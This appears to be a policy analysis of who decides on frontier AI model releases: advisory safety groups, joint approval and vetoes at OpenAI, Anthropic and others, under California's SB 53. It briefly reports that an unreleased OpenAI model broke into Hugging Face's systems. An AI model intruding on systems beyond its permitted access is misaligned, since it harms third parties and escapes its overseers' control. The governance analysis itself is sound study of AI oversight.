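# Advice or Veto: How Much Power Internal AI Safety Bodies Should Have over Model Releases

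## How an AI company decides whether to release a model

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could help someone cause a disaster, for instance by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. An internal safety body, which may be a group, a committee or a single officer, then judges whether the risk is acceptable. If the body objects, some companies let the chief executive release the model anyway, while others require the body's consent.

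These companies are called frontier AI developers, a term California's legislature defined in a 2025 law known as SB 53. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the term to developers that have trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. To count as a large frontier developer, a company must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

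Californian law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a policy on testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. Anthropic voluntarily published the first one in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts eleven other companies that have followed. The nearest equivalent in Europe is a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

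SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", so a release decision covers both public release and wide use inside the company. The statute lets each company choose who makes that decision, and many have not settled this clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and the paper found that most of the frameworks did not make clear who had the final say or a right of veto.

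### From test results to a launch

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff begin with automated tests for each danger the company tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each test, they set in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers dangers with no precedent and requires safeguards even during development.

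The test results go into a Capabilities Report. The safety body, which at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group, reads it and concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or work by outside experts. The group also weighs how sound the tests were, so its conclusion doesn't depend on the scores alone.

If the model has crossed the High threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose conditions that would make a launch acceptable. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts the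 remaining risk. A committee of the board of directors can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

Other companies arrange the steps differently. Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic makes its main assessment in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and some internal ones, and a markedly more capable model released between reports gets a separate analysis. The chief executive and a safety officer approve the report, and the board hears of it afterwards. However, the board and the trust that appoints some of its members must both approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway. At Google DeepMind, according to the comparison in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), "appropriate" bodies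 review and approve plans for responding to a risk, which is a lesser power than approving a release. The comparison names three councils joined by "and/or", so an outsider cannot tell whose approval is needed.

Who decides on a release matters because the written rules leave so much to judgement. If they were precise enough to apply mechanically, a veto would add little. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High-capability model to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It gives no number for how unlikely such harm must be. This gap is common, and every company that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate.

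The test results can be just as unclear. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to meet its legal duties, says that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This practice determines which safeguards the company has to consider, but whether those safeguards are good enough is still a matter of opinion, and the safety staff and the chief executive may disagree.

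### The powers a safety body can hold

The weakest power a safety body can have is the right to be consulted. The body issues an advisory recommendation, which the decision-maker is free to reject. An override occurs when leadership acts against that recommendation. Even the right to be consulted can be limited. OpenAI's leaders, for example, may decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster" a launch.

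A safety body that can delay a release for a fixed period or escalate the decision to the board has more power than one that can only advise. It still cannot make the final decision, but delays cost the company money, and an executive who knows that the board will see the dispute has a reason to settle it first.

Under joint approval, two or more named people must all agree before a company releases a model. At Anthropic, for example, the policy has the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" together.

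A binding veto lets a safety body stop a release, and the executive in charge cannot override it alone. Joint approval, which requires the safety officer's signature before release, gives the same power to block. If the safety body says nothing, however, the model ships under a veto but not under joint approval. Joint approval therefore forces someone to look at every release, while a veto lets its holder concentrate on the doubtful ones. The veto is stronger only in that its holder can stop a release alone, without first becoming a party to the launch.

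Neither advice nor a one-way veto gives a safety body control over releases. The holder of a one-way veto can block a release but cannot compel one, so others may still stop a model the holder has approved. Full decision power includes the ability to make a launch happen, and under OpenAI's framework the chief executive has it, subject to the board. Limiting a safety officer to a one-way veto limits the damage a bad officer can do. Such an officer could block a harmless model for poor reasons or fail to block a dangerous one, but could not release a model over everyone else's objections.

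Board reversal acts on a decision that executives have already made. Before launch, it works much like a veto. After launch, the company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) people have already downloaded. OpenAI's framework allows the board to "reverse a decision" and does not limit this to approvals, so on that wording the directors could also order a launch that the chief executive had refused. The board-level safety committee of the non-profit that controls OpenAI has a narrower power. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that an agreement with California's attorney general allows the committee to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

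All of this describes formal authority, the right to decide under a rule or contract. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, and economists have modelled how one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority. OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors responsible were on their way out. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about AI safety, so the episode doesn't test a release decision, but it does show that a formal right to decide may not bring control over the outcome. A safety body can also have real authority without formal authority, for example when a chief executive cannot interpret a virology experiment and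 so always follows the body's advice.

### Independence and accountability

An internal safety body is independent if it can reach and state an unwelcome judgement without depending on the people it displeases. Bank regulators have faced this problem for longer than AI companies. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026) guidelines give a bank's risk management, compliance and internal audit staff a responsibility "independent from management", and have the board approve who leads them.

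An AI company's safety body has this kind of independence to a degree that depends on four things: who appoints its members, who can remove them, what information it receives, and what resources it controls. An executive who appoints the members can pick agreeable ones. The power to remove members probably matters more, because a chief executive who has it can dismiss an objector before the objection has any effect. If the body sees only what the product team chooses to pass on, that team partly determines the verdict. Resources matter because a laboratory study takes money and staff time, and a body that cannot pay for one has to rely on existing evidence.

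Anthropic applies a stricter standard to the outside organisations that review its Risk Reports. A reviewer may not have a financial interest in the company, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. A salaried employee could hardly meet that standard, so internal reviewers can be independent only to a degree.

Accountability means being identifiable as responsible for a decision, having to explain it, and facing consequences for it. It has three tests to match.

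- **An identifiable decider.** An outsider, or at least the board, can name the person or body that made the decision. OpenAI's framework passes easily, since it names the chief executive or a delegate.
- **A duty to explain.** The decider has to give reasons. OpenAI undertakes to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model.
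- **Consequences.** A bad decision costs the decider something. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fine also falls on the company, and the person who approved the launch may lose nothing.

### One borderline model under four rules

In a hypothetical case, a company gives its new model an automated biology test, on which a score of 60% would suggest that the model has crossed the danger threshold. The model scores 58%, and the gap is within the test's margin of error. The safety body therefore commissions a trial in which 80 volunteers with basic laboratory training attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. Of the 40 who work with the model, 11 succeed, compared with 7 of the 40 who have only a search engine.

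The success rates are 27.5% and 17.5%, a gap of 10 percentage points. Because the groups are so small, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −8 to +28 points, so the results are compatible with a model that gives no help or one that more than doubles a novice's chances. A trial would need roughly 270 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points.

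On Thursday the safety body says no, because it wants three months to run the larger trial and strengthen the filter that blocks dangerous biology questions. The chief executive wants to release the model on Monday, pointing out that nobody has shown it to be dangerous and that a rival launched last week.

Suppose first that the body can only advise, and the chief executive reads its reasons, overrides them and launches on Monday. The body can record its dissent and keep pressing for the better filter, but it cannot delay the launch. With a power to delay for two weeks, it might have won enough time to improve the filter, though not to run the trial. With a power to escalate, it could have taken the case to the board before Monday, and in each case it would be clear who made the decision.

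Under joint approval, the chief executive signs but the head of the safety body does not, so the model does not launch on Monday. The chief executive now needs the safety head's signature to release the model, and the safety head needs the chief executive to agree to pay for a trial with 540 volunteers. They may well settle on a limited release to vetted customers, with the stronger filter in place, while the trial goes ahead. A chief executive who dislikes those terms can wait or, if the company's rules allow it, replace the safety head with someone who will sign. If the two do reach an agreement, both will have signed it, so an outsider will struggle to tell whose judgement prevailed.

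With a binding veto, the safety body must file its refusal before Monday or the model ships. The chief executive can then improve the filter, pay for the larger trial and resubmit the model, or appeal to the board if the rules let directors lift a veto. Even if the trial finds no sign of danger and the body withdraws its objection, the chief executive may by then prefer to wait for the next model. The safety body has no say in that decision, because a one-way veto can only block a release.

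Under board reversal, the directors can overrule a chief executive who has rejected the advice and ordered the launch. They can prevent the launch only if someone tells them over the weekend. If the head of the safety body can call the chair directly and the board meets on Sunday, it can cancel the launch. If the directors learn of the dispute at a scheduled meeting three weeks later, they can have the company shut off access or add the filter, but users will already have had three weeks of answers. If the company had published the weights, it could no longer shut off access. The directors might also look at the same inconclusive numbers and let the launch stand, in which case they would share responsibility for the risk with the chief executive.

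## The case for advice to an executive who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the chief executive the final decision on a release. Under its second version, from April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group decides some questions itself and makes recommendations on others. The company's leaders may also make decisions without involving the group.

### What the group settles and what it only recommends

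A safety review only helps if launches are submitted to it, so OpenAI defines which launches its framework covers. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, unless an earlier Safeguards Report already deals with the risk. That includes every frontier model meant for outside users, an unusually powerful agent that only employees will use, a decision to release the weights of an existing model, and a small update that turns out far more capable than expected. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether a launch is covered.

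The group also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and shape what staff test for. If it finds that a model has crossed the threshold for High capability, the model needs safeguards before release.

Once staff have written the Safeguards Report, the group's role becomes more clearly advisory. It weighs the model's capabilities, the evidence for each safeguard, and the risk that other companies' models already create. It may recommend the launch, ask for more testing or propose conditions, but its options do not include a flat recommendation against release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing severe risks.

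The rules are unclear about what it would mean for the chief executive to override the group at this point. OpenAI requires a High-capability model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before release, and it assigns the group to assess whether they do. If the group finds the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive launches anyway, either the company has broken its own rule or the chief executive's opinion of the safeguards has replaced the group's. Leadership makes "all final decisions", which favours the second reading but does not quite settle the matter.

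The ambiguity could matter under a California law that exposes a company to fines for violating its own published framework. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy that law, and the document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how OpenAI governs deployment.

### How secure the advisers are

Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may then reappoint them. A member who opposes leadership over a launch in the tenth month of a term will need its goodwill two months later to be reappointed. OpenAI says the rotation is meant to bring in fresh views while keeping some experienced members. That purpose is reasonable, but longer, staggered terms could have achieved it too.

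The members are senior employees from across the company. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls them "internal safety leaders", but the framework does not name them. In April 2025, a spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the chief executive may receive one recommendation and never learn that the members disagreed.

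The clause that lets leadership decide without the group, so that the group cannot "filibuster", seems meant to stop members from holding up a launch by never finishing their review. A deadline would be enough to prevent that. The clause goes much further, because it lets leaders skip the review and sets no conditions for doing so.

The clause was already in the first version of the framework, published in December 2023, along with the one-year terms and the chief executive's final say (OpenAI, 2023). Other parts of the design have changed more.

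| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on release | Only models whose risk scores "medium" or lower after safeguards | High-capability models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Appointing the group | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| What directors see | Monthly reports, and each case the group sends to leadership | A board committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
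| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results and safeguards | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks it is warranted and can arrange it |
| What employees see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary, on request |

OpenAI had a technical reason to drop the "medium" ceiling. Under the 2023 rules, staff measured the remaining risk by repeating the capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on. The company later called this method flawed, and a model that refuses dangerous questions in a test may still answer them for a determined attacker. A Safeguards Report that examines each route to harm should give better evidence. But the change also replaced a fixed limit with a judgement, and OpenAI gave directors and employees less automatic access to that judgement at the same time. Under the 2023 rules, the board and the chief executive both received the group's case,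 whereas directors now have to ask for it or rely on someone to tell them.

The group also depends on the staff who do the testing. In 2023, OpenAI gave that work to a dedicated Preparedness team, but it names no such team in the second version. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If testers now work more closely with the product teams, the group will find it harder to learn of problems those teams would rather play down.

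OpenAI may soon change these rules. On 18 August 2026 it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted the same day, describes stronger monitoring, alignment work and security during training but mentions no change to who approves a release.

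The new text does not seem to have appeared yet. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the Critical threshold and linked to the April 2025 version. No post on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November announces a replacement. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still follow the 2025 categories and levels. The advisory group will review the rewrite, but under the present rules it can only make recommendations to leadership about any change.

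### Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind

Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in February 2025, in its own document, also called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Staff send a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance. In it, they have to argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Those executives or their delegates make the final decision. They are still part of management, but their job is to govern AI across the company rather than to sell a particular product. Microsoft also places the process under internal audit and board oversight.

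Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, had specialists from several disciplines assess the remaining risk and left the decision to company leaders. It, too, took the benefits of a release into account.

Google DeepMind's design is harder to classify. Its councils approve plans for responding to a risk. Under its February 2025 framework, if a model had reached a dangerous level of capability that people could misuse, general release also had to wait until an "appropriate" governance body had judged the written safety case adequate. On paper, this is closer to a power to approve than to advice. How much it constrains the company depends on who sits on the body and whether the executives who want the launch can choose which body is appropriate.

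### Whoever owns a risk should decide on it

Risk managers use the term "risk owner" for the person who has authority over an activity and answers for its losses. The first argument for giving safety bodies only an advisory role is that the risk owner should also decide how much risk to take. A chief executive who decides alone cannot blame a safety officer for approving a model that causes harm, and so has a stronger reason to read the test results.

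Many banks and other large companies organise their controls this way, under what the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the three lines model. The first line is the managers who run an activity, who are responsible for its risks and keep them within agreed limits. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who set standards and challenge the managers without taking over their decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, check the work of both and report to the board. They stay out of operating decisions because they could not impartially judge a choice they had helped to make.

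At an AI company, the teams building and selling a model would be responsible for the risk of releasing it, and the safety body would challenge them. Internal auditors could later check whether the safety body saw all the relevant evidence and whether the company kept to the conditions it had accepted. They could also tell the board how often the safety body was overruled. OpenAI's framework provides for outside audits of its security controls, but not for an internal audit of release decisions. A board committee oversees how leadership treats the safety group's advice, but the framework does not give the committee auditors to check the record.

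The three lines model also requires the staff who challenge decisions to be more independent than they are at OpenAI. Under the Basel Committee's guidelines, a bank's board approves who leads these staff, whereas at OpenAI the executive chooses the group that is meant to challenge the executive's own decision. The model also does not require a company to limit its specialists to advice. Many banks need a risk officer's consent for a large loan and still regard the lending managers as owners of the risk.

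A more basic problem is that a chief executive owns the decision but would not bear most of the possible harm. A bank that makes a bad loan loses its own money first, which gives its managers some reason to be careful. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the company might lose customers and lawsuits, but most of the dead would be people with no connection to it. No executive can answer for harm on the scale that OpenAI's framework covers as a manager answers for a failed product. The ownership argument is therefore a good reason to have one identifiable decider, but a weaker reason to trust that person's choice.

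### Advisers who do not decide can criticise freely

A safety officer who can veto a release gets blamed both for blocking a harmless model and for approving a dangerous one, and fear of either gives the officer a reason to slant the evidence. The officer also becomes a negotiator, and may overstate a risk to get a better safety filter. An adviser can report that the evidence is inconclusive and leave the executive to decide how much weight to give it. Staff may also speak more openly to an adviser. An engineer with a worrying but doubtful early result might hesitate to show it to someone who could stop the launch because of it.

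The same reasoning keeps internal auditors out of operating decisions, and it seems sound, though it overlooks other pressures on an adviser. Members of OpenAI's group do not have to defend a decision to launch, but they depend on leadership for their seats and for the resources to carry out any extra safeguards they recommend. If leaders keep rejecting a certain kind of objection, members may stop raising it, and they can justify this by pointing to the instruction to be non-disruptive. OpenAI does not routinely publish the group's advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of this has happened.

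Companies could remove much of the pressure on advisers without giving them a veto. The board could appoint members for three or four years, and only the board could remove them. The group could have its own budget for tests, and any member who disagreed with the chair could send a written dissent to the chief executive and the board. The objection that advisers depend on the executive they advise is therefore strong against OpenAI's design, but much weaker against an advisory body whose members the chief executive cannot replace.

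An adviser with a secure post can speak freely, but the executive may still ignore the advice. Supporters of advice have to assume that the executive wants to know the truth, or at least would face consequences for ignoring it.

### One person can weigh safety against benefits

A body charged with judging risk has little reason to consider what people lose when a release is delayed. AI models help people write software, study diseases and find security flaws before attackers do, and a late release postpones these benefits. The argument for letting an executive decide is that someone has to weigh the benefits against the risk, and the head of the company is responsible for both.

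Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying a launch by three months would remove a small chance of a disaster costing $200 billion. The delay would also cost the company $150 million in profit and its users $100 million in lost benefits. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm from launching now is $20 million, well below the $250 million cost of waiting. A safety body that considered only the risk would delay, while someone who weighed the risk against the cost of waiting would launch. Delay becomes worthwhile only when the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 800.

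Suppose the company would bear $20 billion of the damage and its managers count only the company's gains and losses. Launching now pays, on average, as long as the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 133. If the chance is between 1 in 800 and 1 in 133, launching now benefits the company on average but does more harm than good overall.

An executive need not follow the company's interest, and some may care a great deal about harm to strangers. But the two limits differ only by a factor of six, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. A chief executive who wants to launch can choose a favourable figure from the range of honest estimates. The commercial interest then affects the result without anyone lying, which makes it hard for an adviser to object.

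OpenAI's framework also fits this argument less well than Microsoft's. Microsoft asks for an explicit case that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. OpenAI asks its advisory group whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, but does not tell the group to consider the benefits of the launch. Leadership can consider the benefits when it decides which risks to accept, but OpenAI does not explain how much they should count. An outsider reading the rules would not know whether a very useful model is allowed to carry more risk than a mildly useful one.

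A company can take a middle course by fixing a maximum level of risk in advance and letting the executive weigh benefits and drawbacks below it. OpenAI's "medium" ceiling of 2023 worked roughly like this. The ceiling failed as a measure because the tests behind it were poor evidence of how safe a model would be in use. The division of labour still made sense, because the executive could make ordinary trade-offs but could not abandon the limit during the week of a launch.

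### Urgent decisions cannot wait

An executive can decide in an hour, while a committee of busy people can be slow to agree. Speed sometimes also helps safety. A company may need to replace a model that turns out to have a dangerous fault, or give defenders a new tool while attackers are exploiting a flaw. In such cases, a committee that insisted on its usual review would prolong the danger.

Most of the urgent decisions at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 were about whether to stop something. Since August, its monitoring system has sent the highest-priority alert to safety, security and research staff when a model under training or evaluation appears to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Assessments can move fast too, and OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical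 cyber capabilities in Astra only the night before it announced this. The need for speed is a good reason to let people near the problem stop work without waiting for the chief executive, but it has much less bearing on who should approve a launch.

Launches are urgent mostly because a rival has a model ready or a customer is waiting. Delay can do real harm in these cases, but a company can usually see a launch coming and start the review early. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already has a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly. The group processes a report urgently, and its chair works with leadership on an immediate response. OpenAI could extend that procedure to emergency releases and let leadership go ahead if the group missed a deadline of, say, 48 hours. The chief executive would keep the final decision, and the group would still have a chance to object. Urgency can therefore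 justify a short review, or a provisional decision that the group examines afterwards, but not a general right to bypass the group.

### Whether the company must publish advice it rejects

If leaders had to disclose every override, an adviser with no formal power could still make its warnings harder to ignore. OpenAI's rules don't require this. For major deployments, the company promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluation results, its reasons for the decision, and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". This list doesn't mention the group's recommendation, and the last item wouldn't cover advice that leadership rejected, since that advice was by definition not decisive. OpenAI may also shorten or redact what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property.

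If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protections, its rules require it to acknowledge this publicly. The company has therefore accepted that it can disclose some uncomfortable decisions without giving away secrets. But it has not promised to disclose when it launches a model that its own advisers opposed.

California requires summaries of a developer's risk assessments but not of internal disagreements about them. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed its advisers' support would risk breaking the law, but it could avoid that risk by not mentioning them. In the document it wrote for the Californian law and the European code, OpenAI undertakes to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, "as informed by" its advisory group's recommendations.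 Regulators or investigators could request that record, but the undertaking does not commit OpenAI to publishing the advice.

OpenAI's employees can find out more than the public can. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information, so it would be difficult to hide an override from staff who asked. They can also report a suspected breach of the framework through an internal channel.

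Outside assessors may add another check. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a section on publication. If the assessors published a finding that a safeguard was weak, readers could compare it with OpenAI's reasons for a launch. But because the assessors are evaluating the models and their safeguards, they might never report what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended.

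OpenAI could promise to disclose each override within a month, with a short explanation that leaves out dangerous details. The chief executive would still make the decision, but would have to defend it to people outside the company. Advisers who expect publication may write more cautiously, however, and leaders may press them to soften an objection before it becomes official. OpenAI could reduce these risks by sending the full advice to the board immediately and telling the public only that an override occurred.

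## The case for an officer or body that can block a release

A chief executive who has to publish every override can still release a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) removes that freedom, at least on paper. It requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to join the chief executive in deciding whether a risk assessment is adequate and in approving the development or release plans that depend on it. The policy took effect on 8 July, and no later version appears to have replaced it. Microsoft and OpenAI have also had a joint Deployment Safety Board with the power to approve releases, but Anthropic has published more about how its rule works.

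### What the two signatures cover

Anthropic's specialists draft the Risk Report and invite colleagues, and usually some outside experts, to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the officer receive both the draft and the criticism, so the officer can read objections that the drafters rejected. The report must also explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify their risks, so the officer signs a judgement about benefits as well as risks.

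Two-person approval seems to date from version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, which introduced separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the chief executive and the officer to rule on each report, and its changelog lists no change to who decides since version 2.0. Anthropic had to run full tests when a model was markedly more capable than the last one it had fully tested, or when six months of improvements had built up. The two then decided whether the model could go ahead.

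Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, moved the signatures to the periodic Risk Report. A big launch could easily fall between two reports, and the policy does not name anyone who must approve the separate analysis of a markedly stronger model released in that period. The officer's duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions partly fills this gap. The policy does not define "relevant" and leaves questions of interpretation to the officer, so the number of launches that need the officer's approval may depend on how many the officer asks to see.

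### Whether this amounts to a veto

Anthropic's policy is most naturally read as requiring joint approval, which lets the officer block a release. Two people who must decide together can each withhold agreement, and a duty to approve decisions would be meaningless if the officer could not refuse. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. Neither has a casting vote or can formally appeal to the board. Under a footnote in version 2.2, the company would follow the judgement of the officer or the chief executive on ambiguous passages, which does not help when the two disagree. Version 3.4 has no such footnote and gives judgement calls on interpretation to the officer, who could presumably rule that both must consent.

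The policy also doesn't specify who chooses the officer. It calls the officer "a designated member of staff" and sets no fixed term or grounds for removal. If the chief executive can designate someone else, the officer can block releases only as long as the chief executive tolerates it.

The procedure for amending the policy gives the second signature some protection. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Read literally, this means a chief executive could not ask the board to abolish the second signature without the officer's agreement, though a newly appointed officer might agree.

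### The officer's other job

*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan would succeed Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic does not seem to have named anyone else since. Both men co-founded the company, which exists to build these models, and both have combined the post with a senior technical role there, Kaplan as Chief Science Officer and McCandlish as Chief Technology Officer.

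This has advantages. A chief scientist can tell a sound test from a weak one without relying on the people who ran it. A co-founder is also hard to ignore. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned share sale, a company whose only members are the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. A chief executive who removed Kaplan for refusing a launch would be acting against one of the few people who share that control.

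On the other hand, Kaplan judges the risks of models that his own researchers help build, and as a co-founder he presumably owns a large stake in the company that sells them. Anthropic requires outside reviewers to be financially disinterested, and he would fail that test by a much wider margin than an ordinary employee would.

### The officer's other duties

Besides approving decisions, the officer interprets the policy and proposes changes to it, reviews major contracts, oversees implementation and resources, and receives reports that the company has broken its rules. Some of these duties make the power to block more useful. Reviewing contracts lets the officer object before the company has promised a partner a launch date, when plans are easier to change. Staff who report a breach may bring the officer information that the product teams would not have passed on.

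Interpreting the rules and proposing new ones is more awkward for someone who also has to apply them. An officer who is uneasy about a launch can avoid refusing it by reading the rule generously or helping to rewrite it. A small episode from 2024 illustrates this temptation. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that the new policy then extended the interval to six months. The company disclosed the lapse itself and had a respectable reason for the change, since it found that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. Even so, the person who enforces a deadline should probably not also be one of the two people who propose changing it.

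Reports of noncompliance create a similar conflict, because a complaint about a launch may also be a complaint about the officer who approved it. Anthropic has handled this conflict better. Under version 2.2, anonymous reports went to the officer, but staff could take complaints about the officer's own conduct to the board. Since version 3.0, staff have been able to choose other recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and the board gets quarterly updates.

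The job has shrunk in other respects. Under version 2.2, the officer could order full tests of a model that fell below the usual trigger, and could limit further training when a model came in just under a danger threshold. The officer could use both powers without the chief executive, and potentially long before a launch, but version 3.4 removes them. The officer also had a personal duty to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk. That duty now belongs to the company in general.

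### When the case rests on rivals' models

Anthropic requires its board and the Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the two signatures, when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic uses this term for the argument that rivals' models pose much the same risk anyway. When it also judges the risk across the industry to be high, the report must compare the company's models and safeguards with those of its rivals and describe what the company has done to warn the public and push for regulation.

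The argument that a company should release a model because its rivals are less careful deserves extra scrutiny. It can be true, but every company can make it about every other, and it grows stronger as rivals become more careless. If they all accept it, it sets no limit on how far the total risk can rise. A chief executive and a chief scientist who compete with those rivals every day are badly placed to judge it.

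The trustees have less at stake financially. In its July announcement that former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined the Trust, Anthropic (2026) describes the members as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company. The Trust can generally elect and remove a group of directors who will make up a majority of the board under the structure Anthropic has described to investors. The special approval rule gives the Trust a direct veto over certain Risk Reports. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

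The trustees may be less equipped to handle a technical dispute about a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

A bigger weakness is that the policy does not define a "major role". Drafters can word a report so that rivals appear only as background, and the board and the Trust would then learn of the decision only afterwards. But the officer interprets the policy, and could insist that rivals do play a major role in the case, so it needs the extra approvals. An officer who has doubts about a launch but does not want to refuse it alone may find this power more useful than the signature.

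### From a threshold to a judgement

Under version 2.2, an officer who refused a release could cite a rule. Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. If the required safeguards were not ready, it had to adopt interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do so, it had to withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security against theft, delete the weights. It also had to pause training comparable or stronger models until its security met the standard.

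The rule always left some room for judgment. The two signatories decided whether the evidence was good enough, and a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival went ahead with a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

Version 3.0 made something like this exception the general approach. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore changed its most demanding safeguards into industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

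Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other cases, it commits only to "strongly consider pausing".

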